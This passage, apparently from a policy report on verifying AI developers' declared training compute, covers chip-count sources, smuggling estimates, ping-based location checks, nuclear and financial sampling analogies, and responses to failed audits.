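| Purchase and lease accounts | Chips the developer paid for | Chips that affiliates or partners paid for |
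| Power connections | Chips that a site could run | Sites with their own generators, unknown sites |
| Satellite images | Chips that visible data centres could hold | Chips in small or ordinary-looking buildings |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | None without a known detection rate | Chips that nobody reports |

Sales records are a natural starting point, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. But a record of the first buyer may not identify the user. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that server makers, distributors and resellers can each buy a chip and sell it on before it reaches the user. The recorded buyer can also be a front company. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer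 TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

To set a safe upper limit, auditors would have to assume that the developer owns every chip that nobody can trace. If a manufacturer had sold 5 million chips and could trace 99% of them, the developer could own all of the other 50,000.

Comparing imports with a count on site can reveal chips that are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Sampling only the 86,000 would not have revealed it. The comparison does not show where the other chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

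One manufacturer's records also leave out its competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China. A count of Nvidia's deliveries alone would have missed about a sixth of the combined total. Records that start too late miss older stock. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei relied in 2024 and 2025 on a store of unpackaged chips that TSMC had already made, so TSMC's deliveries in those years would have understated how many chips Huawei could finish.

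Customs records may give a shipment's value instead of the number of chips. In Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases, the average price per chip was about $25,000 in one case involving only H100s and $34,000 for Megaspeed's mix of mostly newer models. A $1 billion shipment could therefore contain about 40,000 chips at the first price or 29,000 at the second. Investigators can narrow the range by combining sources. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China.

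A developer's accounts are more directly tied to the chips it uses, because they should show what it paid to buy or rent them. The accounts give an upper limit only if auditors also have the accounts of every subsidiary and partner that could supply chips. Rented chips are easy to overlook because they appear in the cloud company's inventory and may be in another country.

Electricity gives a much rougher count. Using the earlier power figures for an H100 and its cooling, a site drawing 170 megawatts could be running 81,000 to 131,000 chips. The size of the grid connection gives an even looser limit, because a site may not use all the power available to it. A separate site with 5,000 chips would need only 6.5 to 10.5 megawatts, which a large factory might also use.

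Governments can look for such sites in satellite images without a developer's cooperation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider satellite images and intelligence useful for learning roughly what another country is investing in compute and power. To be deliberately pessimistic, they also assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to find small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other evidence.

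Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers can reveal chips that appear in no commercial record. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A tip can prove that a list is incomplete, but auditors can infer something from the absence of tips only if they know how often a real violation would produce one.

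### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Estimates of chip smuggling illustrate how uncertain that detection rate is. Tavenner writes that, by one estimate, smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the source, but it is probably Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a similar figure of 452,000, but that figure is in Nvidia H100 equivalents; ChinaTalk estimated the number of chips at 378,000.

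Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For the first, it started with indictments and news reports alleging that about 157,000 chips had left legal supply chains, then adjusted that figure for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, though a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%. It bases this assumption partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

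Other estimates give similar totals, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) drew partly on 132 listings in three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's grey-market estimate follows CNAS's method, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's total for 2024, so an error by CNAS could affect all three.

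Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but about a third of China's. Outside records could therefore be accurate on average and still badly wrong about the developers that auditors most need to check. An auditor also cannot turn a national estimate into an upper limit for one company.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could help trace chips after a sale. The CSET study, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed five types of check:

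- physical inspections
- inspections of chips that owners send in by mail
- video inspections
- inventory management software
- geolocation by satellite, network connections or signal delay

Feldgoise and colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, which measures signal delay, met all four criteria.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

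distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply after one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because networks add delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but an auditor could not tell whether a chip was in its declared building or an undeclared one a few streets away. The check also cannot identify who is using the chip.

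Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published earlier by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a ping-based scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise still recommends physical inspections for following up suspicious results. An auditor would also need them to confirm the exact building.

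The server also has to know which chip is replying. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it. They propose recognising the chip by its hardware characteristics instead. In small-scale tests, they identified up to 100% of chips correctly.

If only the developer's listed chips have to reply, a location check can test the list but can't find chips missing from it. The check becomes much more useful if it covers every chip a manufacturer has sold, because auditors could then see which chips were replying from elsewhere and which weren't replying. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central chip register for this kind of purpose. A chip that doesn't reply might be broken, in storage or in use at a hidden site, so a safe upper limit would have to include it until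 someone found it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could supply part of such a register. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use it. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The tool uses server telemetry and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

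Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about a tenth of the number it legally delivered to China alone in 2024. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which models it covers or what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can produce, so it cannot cover much of the older stock.

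The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

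### Rented chips in other countries

A developer can rent chips abroad without importing or owning any. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because export controls generally permitted them when it published the estimate in April 2026. BIS (2026) released a rule on 15 November to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export restrictions.

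The rule took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Shipments to qualifying US companies in those five countries are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

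These licences and reports could give auditors an outside record of some chips abroad. But the limit on remote access does not apply to, for example, a European developer that rents capacity in Malaysia, so auditors would still need that developer's bills or the cloud company's customer records.

### How accurate the outside count must be

Suppose a developer lists 100,000 chips and a rule sets a limit that it would pass at 105,000. The auditors have confirmed every listed chip. They now need an outside upper limit below 105,000, and the accuracy they need depends on what the outside records show:

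| Best outside count | Room before the limit | Largest undercount, as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| 102,000 | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 103,000 | 2,000 | 1.9% |
| 104,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

If the records list only 98,000 chips but the auditors have seen 100,000, at least 2,000 are missing from the records. The auditors should find out why before relying on them.

If the errors in the count are random and follow a normal distribution, the auditors can use a standard error instead of a maximum error. For a 5% risk, the count plus 1.64 standard errors has to stay below 105,000. With a count of exactly 100,000, the standard error can be up to about 3,000 chips, or 3%. But at that standard error, an honest developer with exactly 100,000 chips would fail about half the time, because a count even slightly too high would fail. For that developer to pass 90% of the time,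 the standard error can be at most about 1,700 chips, or 1.7%. Auditors who also rely on a random sample of compute records would have to reserve part of the 5% risk for the sample, so the count would have to be even more accurate.

None of this covers a source of chips that the records omit entirely. Suppose manufacturers' records show 82,000 chips, accurate to within 0.5%, and cloud bills show 15,000, accurate to within 2%. Together these sources account for at most 97,710 chips. If the developer bought about 3,000 more second-hand, the total stays below the limit even if the auditors are wrong about that number by a factor of two. If the auditors have no upper bound on second-hand purchases, the accuracy of the other records does not help.

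Auditors also need evidence that chips the developer says it no longer has are gone. If the developer received 110,000 chips and says that it sold or scrapped 10,000, the auditors must confirm that more than 5,000 of those are gone. A chip in a warehouse may not count toward a limit on chips in use, but auditors would have to check that it stays there. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China.

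### Why the count must be weighted by performance

Auditors need to know which chip models a developer has, as well as how many, to calculate a ceiling on training compute. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI uses the same method. It estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100.

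Suppose the 100,000 listed chips are all H100s and the limit is 105,000 H100-equivalents. The number of unlisted chips that would reach the limit depends on the model:

| Unlisted chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.315 | 15,900 |
| H100 | 1 | 5,000 |
| B200 | About 2.5 | 2,000 |

The ratios follow from the cases in Epoch AI's list. If auditors cannot tell which model a missing chip might be, they have to assume it is the fastest model. The outside count then has to rule out an undercount of 2,000 chips (2% of the list) instead of 5,000.

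ChinaTalk cautions that operations per second do not fully describe a chip. For instance, memory and network speed affect how much of its peak rate a chip can sustain. A ceiling based on peak rates is still safe, however.

The compute that unlisted chips could add also depends on how long they ran. If 5,000 unlisted H100s ran at their peak for 90 days, they could add 3.8×10^25 FLOP, almost twice the decision margin in the earlier example with 40,000 chips. If they arrived in time to run for only the last 30 days, they could add 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which is within the margin. Auditors therefore need delivery and installation dates along with the number and model of the chips.

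## How nuclear and financial auditors check a declared total

Auditors can use chip counts and delivery dates to set a ceiling on training compute, but they still have to test the total that the developer declared. For decades, nuclear inspectors and financial auditors have used random samples to check quantities reported by organisations that may have a motive to misstate them. However, an operator that diverts plutonium or a company that inflates its sales usually claims to have more than it does, whereas a developer that declares a total just below a compute threshold would gain by understating it.

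### The material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Countries declare their material, and IAEA inspectors verify the declarations. The inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022).

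Inspectors treat each plant, or part of a plant, as an account. Between one stocktaking and the next, they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a nuclear fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 600 kg and ships 580 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If the operator measures 116 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for.

At a reactor or storage site, where the material stays in separate, countable items, the discrepancy should be zero. At a plant that dissolves, mixes or grinds the material, some discrepancy is normal because every measurement has an error. Training compute involves both kinds of accounting. Auditors can count the chips, but they can only measure the operations the chips perform, much as they measure plutonium in solution.

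To interpret the 4 kg discrepancy, inspectors combine all the measurement errors into a standard error for the balance. The IAEA expects this to be about 0.5% of the material handled at a plutonium fuel plant, or 3 kg here. The discrepancy is less than two standard errors, so measurement error could explain it and the inspectors would probably not raise an alarm.

A risk-limiting audit would reach a different conclusion from the same figures. The IAEA's test starts by assuming that nothing is missing and looks for evidence against that, while a risk-limiting audit starts by assuming that the declaration is wrong. If 8 kg were missing, the plant would still have a discrepancy of 4 kg or less about 9% of the time. That is above a risk limit of 5%, so the auditor could not confirm from the balance that the plutonium was there. If compute auditors copied the nuclear test, developers would benefit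 from poor measurements, because a larger standard error makes an alarm less likely.

### Sampling the declared items

A nuclear operator's records may show a loss that inspectors mistake for measurement error, or they may still list material that is missing. In the second case, the balance looks correct, and inspectors can find the discrepancy only by measuring the items themselves, usually a random sample of them.

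Let N be the number of items, β the largest acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and d the smallest number of falsified items that could supply the significant quantity. The number to inspect is

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

rounded up. In a store of 1,000 containers with 0.4 kg of plutonium each, someone would have to empty at least 20 to obtain 8 kg. For a 5% chance of missing all 20, the formula gives 139.1, so inspectors would examine 140 containers. As Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain, the formula approximates an exact one, which gives 138 in this case. The formula (1 − p)^n would require 149, because it allows inspectors to draw the same container twice.

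As in the bound for training compute, the sample size depends on how many units someone would need to falsify. But a container can be missing at most the plutonium declared in it, whereas a developer can hide the most training in a chip-hour with no declared training.

The IAEA's formula assumes that every item in a group holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and someone empties the fullest items. If ten of the 1,000 containers held 0.8 kg each, someone would need to empty only those ten, and inspectors would have to examine 259 containers instead of 140. Inspectors could avoid most of this increase by selecting containers with probability proportional to their contents. Auditors can likewise select compute jobs with probability proportional to their capacity.

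Someone could also divert the 8 kg by removing 2% of the plutonium from every container. Any sample would then include falsified items, but a test that could only tell full containers from empty ones would pass them all. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among several measurement methods, some suited to large discrepancies and others to small ones. Compute auditors could similarly use telemetry to check many chip-hours for undeclared training, and exact reruns of a few training steps to look for a small error that affects every record.

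### When measurement error exceeds 8 kilograms

The balance becomes much less useful at a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The main example is the plant at Rokkasho in Japan. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. It uses a formula for the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect:

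detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × plutonium processed between stocktakings

The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645. Setting the alarm at 1.645 standard errors limits false alarms to 5%, and a loss of 3.29 standard errors has a 95% chance of triggering it.

With an error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, Miller's answer for Rokkasho was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. That implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg and a standard error of about 75 kg. The alarm threshold would be 123 kg. A loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for no loss.

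These are projections for a plant that has not opened yet. Japan has repeatedly postponed its completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). The 1% error is an international standard from the 1970s that the IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists, so a modern plant's error might be smaller. It would have to be about 30 times smaller for 8 kg to be detectable from an annual balance.

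Older plants have had discrepancies of this size. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount it had received since 1977. It later attributed 147 kg to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any. At a nearby fuel plant, about 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994, and much of it had stuck to the equipment. Lyman reports that the operator spent $100 million to remove and clean old equipment and install replacements, and reduced the unaccounted amount to less than 10 kg.

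More frequent stocktaking makes smaller losses detectable. Rokkasho would process about 144 kg a week, so the formula gives a detectable loss of 4.7 kg for a weekly balance. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate some of the material while it is still moving through the pipes. Britain's Thorp plant was supposed to have a system for doing this. In 2005, its operator discovered that a pipe had leaked about 190 kg of plutonium over nine months. The first warning came from the plant's material accounts, but only after eight months, far too late to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting a loss within a month.

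Compute auditors may have an easier task at a single cluster than nuclear inspectors have at Rokkasho, where 8 kg of plutonium is about 0.1% of a year's throughput. In the example with 40,000 chips, the decision margin is 6.5% of capacity, slightly more than the 5.9% that Kimpson and colleagues reached with their tightest limit on hidden work. Compute auditors lose this advantage if they have to account for 1.7 million H100-equivalents for a year, because the same margin is then only 0.04% of the ceiling.

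### Seals, cameras and design checks

Inspectors supplement the balance with other checks. They can seal a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the container again. Cameras and radiation detectors record movements between visits. Inspectors also compare the plant with its declared design so that they know where material could enter or leave.

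All these measures keep track of material that inspectors already know about. In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some countries led the IAEA to put more effort into testing whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Its inspectors gained access to more places and now wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that can reveal undeclared work. Baker and colleagues set the same two requirements, correctness and completeness, for declarations about AI.

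Auditors taking an inventory of chips could use seals and cameras to check that nobody had moved a rack of servers since the last inspection, which would reduce the number of repeat visits. But a sealed rack can still run an undeclared job, so auditors would also need to monitor its power use or network traffic.

A gap in that monitoring would be harder to repair than a broken seal. Nuclear inspectors can measure a container's contents again, and the operators at Tokai could look for missing plutonium in old waste and equipment. Computing operations leave no material behind, so if a chip's sensor fails for an hour and no other record of the work survives, auditors must assume that the chip spent the whole hour on undeclared training.

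*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects more broadly to the nuclear comparison, because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but nothing equivalent exists for an AI model's capabilities. The objection has less force for compute, because chips are physical objects. It still applies to the search for undeclared sites, because chips, unlike nuclear material, don't leave particles that inspectors could detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that actively concealed facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips cannot be ruled out. In the 40,000-chip example, only 2,600 unlisted chips would use up the margin.

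Nuclear safeguards also depend on cooperation. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed the system at Rokkasho, who called full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in its success. But a compute audit has to work when the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

### How monetary-unit sampling finds overstatement

Financial auditors also check declared totals, such as the money that customers owe a company. In the late 1950s, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began studying how the firm could use statistical sampling. The usual methods worked badly because most entries were correct, and a sample with no errors gave no sensible margin of error. Stringer and the statistician Frederick Stephan developed a version of monetary-unit sampling that *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes as apparently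 the first.

The method treats each recorded dollar as a separate unit. Auditors list the entries with a running total and select dollars at regular intervals from a random starting point. They check the whole entry that contains each selected dollar, so they are ten times as likely to check a $10,000 entry as a $1,000 entry.

Suppose a company records $10 million in unpaid customer invoices, and auditors want at most a 5% chance of missing an overstatement of $500,000. If the company has overstated the total by that much, at least 5% of the recorded dollars are false, so sampling 59 dollars and finding no false ones is enough. Auditors would check the invoice containing about every 169,500th dollar. They would be certain to check an invoice for $200,000 and would have about a 1% chance of checking one for $1,700.

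The calculation works because a recorded dollar can be overstated by at most one dollar, but understatement has no such limit. If the correct amount of the $1,700 invoice were $501,700, the auditors would still have only a 1% chance of checking it. If the company had left the invoice out, they would have no chance of checking it. HighBond's audit-software manual *Monetary unit sampling* therefore recommends the method for accounts where overstatement is more likely than understatement and no entry is zero.

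Monetary-unit sampling could still be useful for compute when auditors have a trusted ceiling. If the capacity of the listed chips is fixed, a developer that understates its training must overstate its other work or idle time. Auditors can therefore treat the capacity declared for other work and idle time as the recorded value. This method reduced the earlier sample from 45 draws to 33. It would also suit the AI Futures Project's proposed disclosures, because a company hiding capabilities research would have to overstate the share of compute it uses for something else, such as serving customers.

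Financial auditors set the tolerable error by judging how large an error would matter to people who rely on the accounts. For a compute declaration, the decision margin determines the tolerable error, so an understatement too small to matter in a company's accounts could change the outcome for a developer close to the threshold.

### Starting from outside records

A company's unpaid bills are a closer match for training compute than its sales are, because a company looks healthier if it reports fewer unpaid bills. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* cites a 1985 study by Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas in which errors in unpaid bills and purchases tended to be understatements.

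The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, notes that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To look for unrecorded bills, for example, they can select payments the company made after the end of the year. If a January payment was for goods that arrived in December, the bill should have been in December's accounts.

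Auditors can look for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. In an example from ACCA's *Audit sampling*, a company's dispatch notes for the year run from 10,000 to 15,000. The auditors start at a random point, note 10,042, and take every hundredth note until they have 50. They could then look for the recorded sale that matches each note. The numbering also helps them notice if the company has withheld a note.

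A developer below a threshold has a similar reason to leave things out. Compute auditors should therefore draw part of their sample from records outside the declaration and trace each selected item back to it:

| Start from | Trace back to | Omission it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of high power use at a data centre | Jobs declared for those hours | Undeclared work on listed chips |
| Chip-hours on cloud bills | Inventory and job records | Rented chips missing from the inventory |
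| Manufacturers' sales and export records | Inventory | Purchased chips missing from the inventory |

Whether a sample can support a declaration can depend on which records the auditors draw it from. In the 40,000-chip example, the inventory contains 86.4 million chip-hours. Suppose cloud companies billed the developer and its affiliates for 100 million, and the developer says the affiliates used the other 13.6 million for unrelated work. At peak speed, those hours could have supplied 4.8×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the decision margin, so no sample from the inventory could support the declaration. If the auditors draw from all 100 million billed chip-hours instead, at least 5.6% of them must contain undeclared training if the declaration is wrong, and 52 clean draws are enough, seven more than if the inventory were complete. But the bills must cover every chip that could have contributed,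 and the auditors must be able to check the affiliates' jobs as well as the developer's.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a similar check for hardware, in which auditors would take a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through contracts, shipping documents and the receiving data centre's records. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership. Tracing every resale across several countries would also be impractical, so they would use the method mainly for direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries. They give a medium rating to audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers.

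Auditors still have to examine the chips as well as the paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas to pass inspections after the real servers had gone to China. They recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

Financial auditors can also check a company's records against those of outsiders with opposing interests, which compute auditors may not be able to do. A supplier keeps its own record of an unpaid bill and wants the money, so a company would find it hard to hide the debt for long. A cloud company has the same reason to bill for every chip-hour. But when a developer trains on its own chips, the only outside bill may be for electricity, and that bill does not list the jobs. It could show that chips were busy when the developer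 declared them idle. If the developer has declared a job for those hours, the auditors still have to work out how much of the electricity that job needed.

Even a clear omission is harder to measure in compute than in money. Auditors who find a late payment can tell how many dollars were missing from the accounts, but a billed H100 chip-hour with no matching job could have contributed between zero and 3.6×10^18 FLOP. Unless the auditors can find out what the chip did, they have to count the maximum against the decision margin.

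## What follows a failed check, and how repeated checks change the risk

An election audit that cannot confirm the winner leads to a full hand count, which corrects the result if it was wrong. A compute audit might fail because a job record does not match its rerun, or because too many chip-hours are unexplained. The auditors then cannot confirm the declared total, and they have no procedure for finding the true one.

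### Why auditors cannot recount the operations

Election auditors can still examine the ballots weeks after a vote, but compute auditors depend on logs, snapshots and sensor readings saved during training.

The closest equivalent to a recount would be rerunning every job. In the example with 40,000 chips and a declared total of 8×10^25 FLOP, repeating the declared run would occupy the whole cluster for more than eight weeks and would show only that the run took the declared amount of compute. Auditors cannot rerun hidden training, because it does not appear in the records. To find it, they would also have to rerun and time all the cluster's other declared work, then look for chip time that the declared work does not account for.

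Some records may also be gone by the time a check fails. Baker and colleagues note that training data and users' prompts can include medical data or classified intelligence, and that some AI companies offer customers "zero data retention". They suggest that developers could store such data for only a few days if no discrepancy appears, or store only a small random sample. Either option would make routine audits easier to accept, but the developer might not have kept the extra records auditors wanted after a failure. Cost is a minor obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

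### Which substitutes keep the risk limit

If auditors can use extra evidence to accept a declaration after a failed sample, the chance of accepting a false declaration rises, and they have to include the added risk in their calculation. Extra evidence that can only lead them to reject a declaration cannot raise that chance.

For example, suppose a false declaration has a 95% chance of failing the sample. If auditors then clear it after an investigation that would discover the truth half the time, the overall risk is

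5% + 95% × 50% = 52.5%

To keep the overall risk to 10%, the investigation would have to expose about 95% of the false declarations that reached it.

Drawing more records is the closest substitute for election practice, but auditors have to plan for it in advance. In the 40,000-chip example they need 45 clean draws. If they find one bad record and only then decide to draw another 27, accepting the declaration if those are clean, the procedure's overall risk is 7.3%. A fixed sample of 72 that allowed one bad draw would meet the 5% limit, but here a false declaration is accepted without the other 27 draws if the first 45 are clean. A valid plan would be to draw 55 records and, if exactly one is bad, draw another 20 that must all be clean. An honest developer with faulty records for 1% of its chip-hours would pass this test 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the test that requires 45 clean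 draws.

A sequential test lets auditors look at the evidence after every draw. In a version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, they keep a running score that starts at 1. After each draw, they multiply the score by the probability of that result if 1% of records are bad, divided by its probability if 6.5% are bad. A clean draw multiplies the score by about 1.06 and a bad one by about 0.15. If the declaration is false, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditors continue. They can accept the declaration once the score reaches 20, which takes 53 clean draws if there are no bad ones, or 86 clean draws if there is one bad one.

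Examining every log would remove the risk of an unlucky sample, but an understatement within the check's tolerance would still pass in every record.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that the logs omit. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about an undeclared run on a known cluster, including the engineers who ran it, the managers who ordered it and the data-centre staff. For a hidden cluster, the list also includes construction workers, suppliers and finance staff. But nobody knows how often these people would report a violation, so a lack of reports is not a reason to accept a declaration that failed the check. Rewards for whistleblowers might encourage false allegations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report.

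Auditors can keep the risk limit by counting all unexplained compute as training. If sensors in the example failed for 2% of the chip-hours, those hours could have supplied 6.2×10^24 FLOP, or 31% of the decision margin. The auditors would then need 64 clean draws from the remaining hours. If the sensors failed for 6.5% of the chip-hours, the unexplained compute would use up the whole margin.

The last resort is to presume that the model exceeded the threshold. No false declaration can then be accepted after a failed check, but the auditors still do not know the true total, and some models that should be exempt will be treated as covered.

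| Response to a failed sample | Does it keep the risk limit? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Planned extra draws | Yes | The records must still exist |
| Examining every log | Only if the check's detection chance is known | Millions of records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Only as grounds for rejection | Unknown detection rate |
| Counting unexplained compute as training | Yes | Innocent gaps use up the margin |
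| Presuming that the model passed the threshold | Yes | Some exempt models face extra duties |

### Responding to ambiguous findings

Many failed checks will be ambiguous, because an anomaly can have an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses. The mildest is to ask the developer for clarification. In arms control, permanent commissions of experts have handled such questions.

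The next step is a focused investigation, in which auditors might draw more samples from the suspicious cluster or interview more of its staff. The IAEA similarly takes a new physical inventory of a nuclear plant, which is slow and expensive. The expense gives the operator a reason to keep good records. Baker and colleagues argue that an investigation at least partly resolves the ambiguity, even if it finds no clearer evidence of a violation. For a risk limit, however, finding nothing helps only if the investigation had a known and high chance of finding a real violation.

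If doubt remains, the auditors could ask for more intrusive access. A confidential test that normally reports only pass or fail could release more detail, and eventually people might read the developer's code. Such access could settle what a job did, but it would expose trade secrets.

In extreme cases, auditors could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A pause would stop the compute total from growing, but it would not reveal how large the total already was. It also requires much less technology than monitoring. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-expert blogger, predicts that a treaty to pause training today would probably rely on shutting down data centres because the technical tools are not ready.

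Baker and colleagues also consider ways to deter a developer from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one, using either partial penalties or penalties that apply with some probability. Suppose each ambiguous finding carried a 10% chance of the full penalty. A developer that produced one every month would have a 72% chance of at least one penalty in a year. An honest developer with a 5% chance of an ambiguous finding each month would have a 6% chance of at least one penalty in a year, which may be hard to defend if the penalty is large.

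### What the EU can demand

Auditors can take few of these steps without legal powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

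If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through software interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention chips or data centres. Auditors can learn little about a model's training compute from access to the finished model. Source code would help them count the operations in a training step, but not the number of steps the developer ran.

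Erben and colleagues note that direct verification would require giving a regulator or trusted third party access to the hardware. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce its law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request usage data from their cloud companies and submit it as evidence of compliance. This could help a developer clear up an ambiguous finding, but a developer hiding a violation would have no reason to request the data.

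### Outside checks in the 2026 proposals

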